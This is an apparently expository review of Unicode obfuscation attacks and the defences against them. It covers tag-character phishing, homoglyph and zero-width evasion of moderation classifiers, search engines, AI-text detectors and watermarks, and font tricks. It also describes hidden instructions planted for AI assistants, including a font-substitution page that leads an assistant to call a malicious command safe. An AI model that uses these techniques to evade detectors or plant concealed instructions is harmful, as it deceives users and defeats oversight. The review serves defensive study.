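A network that works with whole words no longer recognizes "hate" once a single inserted character splits it, and inserting more makes no difference. A network that works with characters and turns each unknown one into an "unknown" token gets more noise with every insertion. If it drops unknown characters instead, the original word is restored and the attack fails. Today's language models mostly work with pieces of words, and Li and colleagues found that their tokenizers rarely drop invisible characters. Classifiers built on such models are therefore vulnerable,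 but we can't tell from these small networks how badly.

### The 2026 phishing campaign

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, September 2026) describes a phishing campaign that Microsoft found by accident. "ASCII smuggling" is a popular name for hiding text in tag characters. Microsoft's researchers had written a search rule for emails containing these characters, expecting to find hidden instructions to AI assistants.

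Their first version matched any code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It kept raising false alarms, all on messages containing the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, the three emoji flags that include tag characters. After they excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless, coming from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

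The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. The sender sent mail mostly on weekdays and almost none at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk mail. Weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80% by late March and dropped sharply after May 15, though a small number of messages continued until mid-June.

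The messages offered business loans and credit lines, and those that Microsoft examined contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single TAG SPACE (U+E0020), the invisible counterpart of the ordinary space, inside words such as "funding":

fun + U+E0020 + ding

The word grows from seven bytes to eleven, but the recipient still sees "funding". Any other invisible character would also have split the word. Microsoft notes that spammers usually choose zero-width spaces, no-break spaces or soft hyphens, and that some filters may handle those but miss tag characters. NFKC would not have restored the word, but software that followed the criteria of Freytag and colleagues would show an empty box in the middle of it.

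About 96% of the matched messages came from domains with names built from a small set of words like "capital", "guardian" and "boost". The sender relayed them through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing company whose good reputation makes such mail harder to distinguish from ordinary advertising. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its content checks give the same result with and without the invisible characters. If that is right, the plain versions would have passed its checks too.

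It isn't clear how much the trick helped the sender. Microsoft found that more than 99% of the messages were caught by layers that did not depend on detecting tag characters, such as sender and link reputation, authentication checks and learned spam classifiers. This is good evidence for using several kinds of filter, but it doesn't measure the effect of the TAG SPACE itself. Measuring that would require comparing disguised and plain messages from the same senders, and Microsoft gives no such comparison. The wider campaign began before the sender adopted tag characters and continued after the sender dropped them, so they were evidently not essential to it.

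### Earlier tests on commercial services

Pajola and Conti also tested 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 1,094 hateful tweets that each contained at least one negative word, and altered these words in the same two ways as before. For the services that rate toxicity or negative sentiment, the median scores were as follows (1 is the most toxic or most negative):

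| Service | Unaltered | One per negative word | Between all its letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator (offensive language) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend (sentiment) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language (sentiment) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson (sentiment) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics (sentiment) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

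Pajola and Conti count 11 of the 12 services as vulnerable and eight as heavily affected. The two moderation services are among the 11, but they held up well. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective would still have hidden the typical altered tweet, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. Pajola and Conti suspect that these services work with characters because their developers expected misspelled text. The same companies' sentiment services did much worse, so the robustness of one product is little evidence that a company's other products are robust.

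Google Translate also turned the English sentence "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you" when the sentence contained zero-width characters. Such an error could mislead a moderator who relies on machine translation to judge a comment.

Later that year, Boucher and colleagues tested a stronger attack that searched for the few most harmful changes to a sentence instead of altering every negative word. Their program started with 32 random sets of changes, sent each version of the sentence to the target, combined the most successful sets, and repeated this up to ten times. It could make at most five changes per sentence. They compared invisible characters, homoglyphs, bidirectional controls and *deletions*. A deletion adds a letter followed by a backspace character (U+0008). Some software hides both characters, but they remain in the stored text.

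In a test on 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, bidirectional controls and deletions each weakened IBM's open-source toxicity classifier, by up to 75%. In one example, five deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. But deletions are hard to use in practice because most programs don't copy the erased letters and many browsers show traces of them.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier. They also failed against two models that recognise names and emotions and are based on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, probably because these models' tokenizers discard the characters, as mBERT's does. An attacker therefore has to find out which characters work on each target. The attack needs many attempts per sentence, and in the toxicity test it also used the classifier's exact scores. A social network normally reveals only whether a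 post stays up, but that may not protect it much. In a test on another task, the attack succeeded 80.0% of the time with the scores and 79.6% with only the final label.

### Search engines

A search for an ordinary word may miss pages that contain a disguised version of it, and a search for the disguised version may return mainly those pages. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) explains how a fraudster could use both effects. The fraudster publishes several pages that praise a useless drug, makes the same invisible change to the drug's name on each, and then advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. The attack affects people who copy the name into a search box, but not those who type it. People who copy it find the fraudster's pages at the top of the results, because almost no other page contains that exact string.

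To measure this, the researchers made altered copies of articles from Simple Wikipedia, a version of Wikipedia in basic English. They put an invisible character between every two neighbouring characters, replaced each character with a homoglyph, or stored the text backwards inside a right-to-left override so that it displayed normally. They indexed the whole encyclopedia in Elasticsearch, a free search program that organisations run on their own documents, and used 100 articles for Google and Bing. After a year, Google had still not indexed some of the pages. The researchers counted a page as hidden if a search for its ordinary title did not return it among the first results.

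In a second experiment they put up to nine changes into each of 100 questions and searched the open web. They measured the loss of results as

loss = 1 − (results shared by both queries / results of the clean query)

The table gives the increase over unaltered text in both experiments.

| Change | Pages hidden, Google | Pages hidden, Bing | Pages hidden, Elasticsearch | Results lost, Google | Results lost, Bing |
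|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% | 21% | 61% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 98% | 99% | 77% | 88% |
| Right-to-left override | 100% | 77% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Google's resistance to the two joining controls seems to be recent. In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" gave about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners gave none. Boucher and colleagues reported this to Google, which presumably then began to ignore the joining controls. Google had not made the same change for the zero-width space by the time of the second study.

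In the chatbots that Bing and Google offered for search in 2023, zero-width characters altered 18% to 37% of the web sources cited, while homoglyphs and right-to-left overrides altered 93% to 100%. The language model behind each chatbot may have recognised words with zero-width characters inserted more easily than words spelled with look-alikes or a reversed title.

Plagiarism checkers look for matching passages, so they face the same problem as search engines. Boucher and colleagues gave Grammarly's checker 50 famous quotations altered with the heaviest version of each change except deletions, and it recognised none of them. But *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's style with homoglyphs, describes Turnitin, which many universities use, as apparently resistant to homoglyphs.

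The most recent of these search measurements show that major search engines lacked a basic cleaning step in 2023. Google or Bing may have added one since.

### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of moderation mostly use changes that a reader can see. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming platform Twitch, found that its filter caught far fewer offensive phrases when they had spaces or punctuation inside a word. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors with new samples. DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters in a text's most important words, succeeded in 79% of cases against one detector, about one percentage point more than in the original test. Someone who only wants to insult people therefore doesn't need invisible characters. Such characters are more useful to a phisher, whose message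 has to look professional.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of how modern language models handle altered Chinese text. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. A writer can replace 加 ("add") with its two parts, 力口, or with the Japanese letters カロ, which look almost the same. The study altered 980 short texts in this way and gave both versions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time.

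The changes made the models miss 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 4.7 points more of the harmless ones. Changing only the words that made a text harmful hurt performance more than changing only the words around them, as one would expect if the models no longer recognize the harmful words. Blocking more posts wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because sites would then block even more harmless posts with unusual spelling.

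On the altered texts, the models kept 75.7% of the judgments they had got right on the originals. Their overall accuracy on four categories fell by only 5.0 points, so they must also have got many altered texts right after misjudging the originals. Some of the changed judgments were therefore probably borderline. The categories were hard for people too, since the two annotators often disagreed before settling on final labels.

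Stripping invisible characters can't repair this kind of disguise because all the characters are visible. Folding with a lookup table can turn the Japanese カ back into the Chinese 力, but it replaces characters one at a time, so it can't join 力 and 口 into 加.

### When a rare character gives the sender away

A disguise may make a message easier to catch, if few honest writers would use the same characters. How much a character reveals depends on how common it is in each kind of message:

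odds after finding it = odds before × (share of unwanted messages with it / share of legitimate messages with it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of unwanted English emails contain a tag character outside a flag emoji, and one in a million legitimate emails do. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the email is unwanted by 10,000. If 80% of both unwanted and legitimate Persian emails contain a zero-width non-joiner, finding one doesn't change the odds.

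Microsoft recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign in email, and the campaign supports this for English. But before February 9, most of the matches were harmless even excluding the flags, so a filter that blocked every message with a tag character would have blocked mostly innocent messages, though only a tiny part of all legitimate mail. Microsoft therefore suggests combining the characters with other evidence, such as finance-themed sender names and the weekly rhythm. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, similarly recommends detecting hidden program code by looking for scripts that contain many invisible characters and then decode and run something.

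Joining controls have ordinary uses, so a filter that counted each one as suspicious would mainly penalize people for their language. Persian writers need the non-joiner for standard spelling. In Hindi, a non-joiner can keep two consonants from merging into one shape, and a joiner can signal that the first should take a special half-form. Even English messages contain joiners, inside emoji that combine several people into a family. These uses are a problem for Pajola and Conti's proposal to reject or clean any text with zero-width characters, which assumes that "normal English sentences" should not contain them.

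Checking the neighbouring letters helps a filter spot suspicious non-joiners. A non-joiner between two Latin letters, such as one splitting "funding", is unusual even in a Persian inbox. The test is much weaker within Persian words. Some Persian letters, such as د and ر, never connect to the letter after them, so a non-joiner after one of them changes nothing on screen but still breaks a string match. To detect it, the filter would need to compare the word with its normal spelling.

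A filter can avoid part of this problem by deleting all invisible characters from a temporary copy of the message and searching that copy. The recipient still gets the original with its joiners. A few Persian words, such as those for "names" and "a letter", become identical in the copy, but this matters little if the filter is only looking for known spam terms. Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match" amounts to the same thing, since it means removing invisible characters as well as applying NFKC. The filter should record which characters it found before deleting them, so that this warning sign is not lost.

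Developers need to test any such rule on ordinary messages as well as attacks. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers first set its thresholds on 172 prompts from a collection of 520 harmful ones, with no harmless text. The resulting classifier flagged every harmless text as well. When they set the thresholds again on a mix of harmful and harmless text, the false-positive rate fell to 5.5%, but the average score on all 520 harmful prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50. A rule for invisible characters could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on English spam.

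### Reading the page as an image

A filter can also classify the text the recipient sees instead of the stored characters. It renders the message as an image, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text, and passes that text to the classifier. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, and text stored in reverse appears in the order the recipient reads it. The filter needs no list of suspicious code points, and developers can add this step without retraining the classifier. Microsoft reports that its email protection can render and read messages this way.

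Boucher and colleagues tested the OCR defense on an English–French translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each of their four tricks. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, bidirectional controls or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs, which the OCR program misread more often than normal text. But the program sometimes misread normal text too, which lowered the model's BLEU score (a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one) by 6.2% on unaltered sentences.

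The test favoured OCR, because the researchers had trained the program on the same font they used to draw the sentences. Emails and web pages come in many fonts, sizes and layouts. Better OCR would reduce the errors, but a filter would still have to draw and read every message, which takes far more computing time than deleting characters from a string. A filter could save computing time by using OCR only on messages that contain characters unusual for their language.

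Models that accept images directly don't remove the difficulty either. Wang and colleagues gave some models their altered texts as images. They warn that this can preserve the shape of a character that a tokenizer handles badly, but can also introduce reading errors before the model judges the text.

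## AI-text detectors under character changes

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools and publishers use detectors to check authorship, and AI developers need a way to limit machine-written text in their training data. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes students who lost marks or faced misconduct investigations after accusations they denied, and notes that an author can lose a book contract over a false finding. Researchers therefore usually fix the false-positive rate first, for example at 1% of human texts, and then measure *recall*, the share of machine texts that the detector catches.

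### How detectors score a text

Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The basic measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave a token based on the preceding tokens. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their writing usually has lower log-perplexity than human writing. The simplest detectors use log-perplexity directly (log-likelihood) or each token's position in the model's ranked predictions (log-rank). Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's probability with those of alternative tokens. Binoculars divides log-perplexity by the cross-entropy between two related models' predictions and treats a low ratio as a sign of machine text.

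Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled as human-written or machine-written. Many start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and add a final layer that classifies the text. Like learned spam filters, they depend on the tokens they receive, even though they don't calculate perplexity.

### Why the same change can push scores in opposite directions

Homoglyphs usually make a text look less predictable, because a language model gives low probabilities to the rare tokens they produce. Creo and Pudasaini (2024) explain in *SilverSpeak* that this raises log-perplexity, which makes machine text look human.

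Enough zero-width characters can have the opposite effect and lower a text's average surprise. The most widely used test, which Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAID*, inserts U+200B at every other character. After a few repetitions, a language model can probably predict the next U+200B almost perfectly. These easy tokens lower the average surprise, while the broken words between them raise it, so the net effect depends on the model.

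Homoglyphs can raise or lower a detector's scores depending on which language model it uses, even when the models receive the same tokens. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Adding homoglyphs raised the share of machine texts flagged from 38% to 61% with GPT-2 but lowered it from 69% to 8% with GPT-Neo. The two models use the same tokenizer, so the difference must come from what they had learned to predict.

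Trained classifiers fail for another reason. Creo and Pudasaini plotted the inputs to the final layer of ArguGPT, a detector built on RoBERTa. Unaltered human and machine texts formed two separate groups. With 10% of characters replaced, both kinds of text formed a single third group, away from the other two. The final layer had never learned to separate texts in this region, so it labeled them all as human, though another classifier could as easily label them all as machine-written.

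Homoglyphs also damage statistical *watermarks*, which some developers build into a model's output. In the version that Creo and Pudasaini tested, the generator uses the previous token to pick a list of "green" tokens and then favours them. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and γ is the share that would be green by chance. A homoglyph changes its own token and the green list for the next one, so the count falls towards the chance level. With 10% of characters replaced, the detector did no better than guessing.

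### Homoglyph tests since 2020

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, tested a RoBERTa detector on 5,000 texts generated by GPT-2. The detector caught 97.44% of the unaltered texts. It caught 13.57% when they replaced 1.5% of the characters, choosing only a's and e's, and 0.26% when they replaced every a and e with its Cyrillic look-alike.

The altered texts didn't resemble human writing either. Wolff and Wolff checked where each word ranked among a small GPT-2 model's predictions. The average rank was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine text with homoglyphs. They concluded that the detector had learned what is typical of machine text and classified everything else as human.

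Later tests covered more detectors. Creo and Pudasaini tested seven and measured how well their verdicts correlated with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.17 with 5% of characters replaced, and to −0.01 with every possible character replaced. Dugan and colleagues found large differences between detectors. At a 5% false-positive rate, homoglyphs cut recall from 85.0% to 9.3% for the commercial detector Originality and from 79.6% to 37.7% for Binoculars, but only from 66.5% to 66.2% for GPTZero, which is also commercial.

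Creanga and Dinu repeated the 2020 experiment on a newer RoBERTa detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026). When 5% of characters were replaced, 13% of machine texts escaped detection. That share was 32% with 10% of characters replaced, 40% with 15%, and 41% with either 20% or 30%.

This plateau looks better for the detector than the 2020 result, but at the same default threshold the detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives but cut recall to 1.2%, even on unaltered machine text. The 41% is therefore partly a product of the threshold and is little evidence of how a usable RoBERTa detector would perform.

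Creanga and Dinu suggest that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. With RoBERTa, homoglyphs seem to produce rare tokens but not unknown ones. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that RoBERTa's tokenizer produced four times as many tokens for texts with homoglyphs as for the plain versions, but no unknown tokens.

### Altering human texts as well

Most robustness tests alter the machine texts and compare them with untouched human texts. Shill and Nandi argue that this hides half of the effect, because human texts may contain unusual characters too. They made each change to both kinds of text and compared the results using *AUROC*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, where higher means more machine-like. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near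 0 means that the detector ranks the two kinds the wrong way round. They calculated two versions:

- one-sided AUROC: altered machine texts against clean human texts
- two-sided AUROC: altered machine texts against altered human texts

They took 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, covering eight kinds of writing such as news, recipes and Reddit posts. They applied RAID's 11 changes to all of them and ran nine detectors. They set each detector's threshold using half of the clean human texts, so that it flagged only 1% of them. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1%, close to the 1% target.

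When zero-width spaces were inserted into the texts, the log-likelihood detector was in effect detecting the spaces. Its AUROC was 0.752 on clean text. This rose to 0.996 when only the machine texts were altered (one-sided), but fell to 0.576, close to guessing, when the human texts were altered too (two-sided). At the 1% threshold, the detector flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human texts.

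Both AUROC values can be correct. If the average clean human text scores 0 and the average clean machine text scores 1, Shill and Nandi's reported shifts from zero-width insertion are 2.3 units up for human texts and 1.4 for machine texts. The new averages are 2.3 and 2.4, so the altered machine texts score far above clean human texts but barely above altered human texts.

These are the results for zero-width insertion on RAID with seven of the nine detectors:

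| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Altered machine texts flagged | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |
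| RADAR (trained) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

The two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, flagged none of the altered texts, but their one-sided values are at opposite ends of the scale. RADAR scored the altered texts above most clean human texts but below its threshold, while RoBERTa scored them below nearly all clean human texts.

A detector can falsely flag more human text when it uses a better language model. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts as AI-written when it used GPT-Neo and 99.9% when it used a pair of larger Falcon models, even though the Falcon pair did better on unaltered text.

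Shill and Nandi repeated the study on DetectRL, a second collection with different subjects and generators. There, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts with zero-width characters. Across both collections, the one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and change, and 31 of those increases were statistically significant. The two-sided AUROC never rose significantly.

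*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) seems to contradict the Binoculars result. It also used RAID's zero-width texts and the Falcon models, but found that recall fell from 75.5% to 2.0%. Different cut-offs probably explain most of the gap. Binoculars flags a text as machine-written when its ratio is below the cut-off. *NormDetect* allowed only 0.1% false positives, which put its cut-off near 0.80, while Shill and Nandi's was 0.869. The altered machine texts had an average ratio of 0.85, which is low enough to be flagged at 0.869 but not at 0.80.

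The 98% is not an estimate of how often real writers face false accusations. Hardly anyone writes with a zero-width space at every other character, and Shill and Nandi didn't test texts with only one or two, which copying is more likely to introduce. All the texts were in English, so the study doesn't cover the joiners that Persian and Hindi writers use. The study does show that a detector can score high on one kind of text and still completely fail to tell human from machine text.

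### What cleaning restores

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts by stripping zero-width characters, replacing homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. They scored the cleaned texts with the same thresholds as before. The log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate under zero-width insertion fell from 0.985 to 0.010, and all nine detectors regained the recall they had on unaltered text.

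Cleaning restored 97% of the zero-width texts byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the original, such as compatibility variants. A program that only needed to undo this attack could avoid these changes by leaving out NFKC.

Homoglyphs were harder to reverse exactly. Only 31% of the texts matched their originals after cleaning, mainly because RAID sometimes replaces capital I with the Cyrillic letter І (U+0406), which is missing from the table of 47 pairs. The few leftover letters had little effect on the detectors, whose recall returned to between 86% and 104% of its level on the unaltered texts.

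Creanga and Dinu's results also show that folding is the step that matters for homoglyphs. With NFKC alone, 41% of their altered texts still escaped detection, as expected, because NFKC does not merge look-alike letters from different scripts. When look-alikes were folded using a small table, 2% of the texts escaped.

Cleaning appears to do little harm on ordinary English text. Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars on 7,521 unaltered human texts, and it flagged seven both with and without cleaning. Their cleaning step handled 37 Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs and seven punctuation marks, then applied NFKC normalization and deleted all format characters.

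### A small folding table or the full list

Unicode's list of confusable characters is much longer than the tables in these studies. Shill and Nandi compared their 47 pairs with the 1,861 entries in the list that map to an ASCII character:

| | Small table | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Homoglyphs reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean texts changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
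| Clean texts changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors with more false positives on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list reverses more substitutions but also rewrites many more texts that nobody had disguised. It can also restore the wrong letter, for example by turning a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l. This may be why recall didn't improve overall. On RAID's homoglyph texts, four detectors had lower recall with the full list than with the small table, three had higher recall and two had the same.

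The comparison favours the small table in two ways. Shill and Nandi's table covers nearly all the characters that RAID's attack uses, so its 99.3% on RAID is unsurprising, and on DetectRL it missed more than a third of the substitutions. The full-list version apparently also collapsed repeated spaces, since it repaired RAID's extra-space attack and the small table alone did not. When Shill and Nandi added this step to the small table, one detector produced additional false positives, whereas the table alone had added none. The small table still did less harm to clean text, but its success depends on predicting which homoglyphs an attacker will choose.

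### What a robustness score measures

If two detectors differ only in whether they clean their input, the one that cleans will look far more robust. Mady and colleagues measured this on RAID's hidden test, whose answers only the benchmark's organisers have. They trained otherwise identical classifiers on cleaned or uncleaned text, and tested each with and without cleaning the input. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall on homoglyphs and zero-width spaces was as follows:

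| Training text | Test input | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Uncleaned | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Uncleaned | Uncleaned | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Uncleaned | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The last classifier also detected 96.98% of unaltered machine-generated texts, so cleaning removed the effect of both attacks. For the other attacks, such as misspellings and paraphrases, recall stayed within about a percentage point of its level on unaltered text or varied in the same way for every classifier.

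Two attacks are enough to change a detector's overall score. For the classifier trained on cleaned text, cleaning the test input raised recall on the whole benchmark from 79.48% to 94.52%. Each result comes from a single training run, and in a separate check three runs of one set-up differed by up to 10.68 points. Differences between runs can't explain this gain, though, because both scores come from the same trained model.

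Mady and colleagues saw the same effect with Fast-DetectGPT. On the same kinds of text, cleaning raised its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width texts and from 0.683 to 0.873 for homoglyph texts, but hardly changed it for the other categories.

These results make older robustness scores hard to interpret. GPTZero's loss of only 0.3 points to homoglyphs in 2024 could mean that its model recognises altered words, or that the company folds homoglyphs before the model receives the text. Either way, the score is useful to a customer, but it doesn't show which model is better. Shill and Nandi recommend that researchers report false positives on altered human text and state whether they cleaned the input.

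However, cleaning the training data can do harm. RAID contains several altered copies of each text. When Mady and colleagues cleaned a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, because many altered copies had become identical to their originals. Removing the duplicates also removed the examples from which a classifier could learn about these attacks. This explains the first row of the table, where the classifier was trained without homoglyph or zero-width attacks and tested on uncleaned text.

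The cleaning step suits only English. It turns é into e and deletes every joiner, so it would misspell French and Persian. The paper does not claim that the method works for other languages.

### Changes that cleaning cannot undo

Cleaning restores a text only if the attack left the words intact. A synonym is written in ordinary characters, so nothing in the text shows which word it replaced. In Shill and Nandi's tests, RAID's synonym attack changed about a fifth of the words and cut the recall of Binoculars from 74% to 30%. Machine text consists largely of highly probable words, so swapping some of them for less likely ones removes much of what a likelihood-based detector measures. The AUROC of the two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03. Synonyms caused almost no false positives on human text.

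Paraphrasing has a less consistent effect. After a single rewrite by DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, the one-sided AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its recall at the 1% threshold fell from 74% to 68%. DIPPER seems to leave detectable traces, since Binoculars also flagged 14% of the human texts DIPPER had rewritten. Whether these are false positives is debatable, because a language model chose the final wording. Creanga and Dinu's classifier still caught 95% of machine texts after a general chat model had rewritten them three times. However, Shill and Nandi cite other work in which paraphrasers designed for evasion defeated detectors.

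In Cui and colleagues' stricter test, Binoculars caught only 14.5% of texts with synonym substitutions and 45.9% of paraphrased texts, even after cleaning. Unaltered text can be just as hard to detect. In Shill and Nandi's study, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did worse than guessing on text sampled from MPT, an older open model (AUROC 0.430).

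## Web pages and PDFs whose text differs from what people see

The disguises described so far depend on unusual characters. Ordinary characters can also mislead a program that reads a web page or PDF, because fonts, stylesheets and layout commands determine what appears on the screen. Some authors use this to keep their writing out of AI training data, and others use it to give an AI system text that its user can't see.

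### How scrapers obtain text

A scraper is a program that downloads pages and saves their text. The method that takes the least computing power is to request a page's HTML, remove the tags and keep the rest. Such a scraper doesn't load stylesheets or fonts or run scripts, so it saves text that a stylesheet hides and misses text that a script adds. The server may also send the scraper different HTML from what it sends people. Akamai's *Thwarting AI Bots with Edge Content Rewriting* describes a proxy that receives a bot's request and replaces chosen parts of the page, such as prices, before sending the page to the bot.

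A scraper that uses more compute opens the page in a browser, which applies the styles and runs the scripts. It can leave out elements that the browser doesn't display, but it usually still saves code points, so a misleading font affects it too. OCR avoids this problem, but it is slow and error-prone, as it is in spam filters, and it loses links and headings.

A PDF consists largely of commands that draw characters at given coordinates. To extract its *text layer*, a program converts the character codes in these commands to Unicode without drawing anything. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) explains that extraction tools read characters in the order of the commands in the file, which may differ from the order people read them on the page. Its method scrambles the order of the commands in AI-generated documents, so the page looks normal but an AI-text detector receives jumbled characters.

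### Fonts that draw different letters

A font contains a table that links code points to glyphs. In one common format, the font stores an offset for each range of codes, and the glyph's number is the code plus the offset. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) shows how to make the code x1 look like x2 by replacing its offset d1 with a new one, d1′, so that

x1 + d1′ = x2 + d2

The letter b has the code 98 and p has 112. If a font normally uses the same offset for both, raising the offset for b by 14 makes the stored word "bay" appear as *pay*. Scraping or copying the word still gives "bay".

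*Prevention of Web Scraping and Copy and Paste of Content* (Wei et al., 2024) is a patent application for fonts of this kind. A much more public example is Sans AI, a free tool from RMIT University, the Australian Writers' Guild and the advertising agency TBWA Melbourne. *Sans AI is a font readable by humans* (Bledsoe, 2026) described the tool at its launch. MacWright (2026) examined its output in *Sans AI* and found that the "Web" setting replaces each letter with a private-use code point and supplies a font that draws these code points as letters. It also adds invisible characters and right-to-left overrides. A scraper that discards the font saves none of the author's text in legible form.

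Sans AI also puts an English notice into the page, inside a one-pixel box that the browser clips so that people don't see it. The notice tells AI systems that the author has not consented to any use of the text. A simple scraper saves this notice as its only readable text, in place of the article.

The encoding looks easy to break. In MacWright's sample, each repeated letter keeps the same code. For example, the letter o is U+EE1D in "so", "how", "does" and "work". If this holds for longer texts, Sans AI's output is a simple substitution cipher, which a program could solve from letter frequencies. A scraper that kept the font could also render each glyph once and identify it by OCR.

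Positive Technologies' *Font glyph substitution attack* (2026) describes a page whose HTML looks harmless to a language model while its font shows the user a malicious command. If the user asks an assistant to check the page, it may wrongly say the page is safe.

### Reversed words and look-alikes

Social networks choose their own fonts, so Sans AI's "Social" setting can change only the characters. In MacWright's sample, it turns "Okay" and its comma into 15 code points. Ten of them are invisible, three of the letters are Cyrillic, and a right-to-left override reverses the order on screen.

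Stripping and folding turn this into ",yakO". To recover the word, a program has to put the characters into display order before it deletes the override, because afterwards nothing shows which characters to reverse. Reversing every word at the end doesn't work, because the tool stores "thing" as two separately reversed pieces, "ht" and "gni", and reversing them as one word gives "ingth". OCR needs none of these steps. MacWright thinks the setting probably confuses scrapers only mildly, and points out that look-alike letters often break screen readers.

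### Decoy words and characters

With ShieldFont, a free font from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, a page's HTML contains decoy words, and the browser displays the author's real words in their place. Fonts have substitution rules for purposes such as joining f and i into one shape, and TechSpot explains that ShieldFont uses these rules to swap entire words.

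ShieldFont replaces roughly a quarter of content words, according to documentation cited in Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*. The decoys keep the sentences grammatical, which makes them more likely to pass AI quality filters, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. Some replacements do break the grammar. The paragraph that a crawler would save from ShieldFont's *Live demo* includes "every walk that dubbed into a overview". Still, ShieldFont's output is harder to filter than a page full of private-use code points, which a pipeline can easily reject, because it consists of ordinary English words with a false meaning.

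Authors can also add decoy text that the browser hides. *ExpShield* (2024) lists several methods, including tiny type, positions outside the visible page, zero-width characters and HTML comments. A basic scraper may save these additions as part of the text, while a reader sees only the original. A browser can help a scraper remove many of them because it calculates the size and position of every element. *ExpShield* also notes that scripts that hide content work less well against scrapers that can run JavaScript.

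### What these methods cost readers

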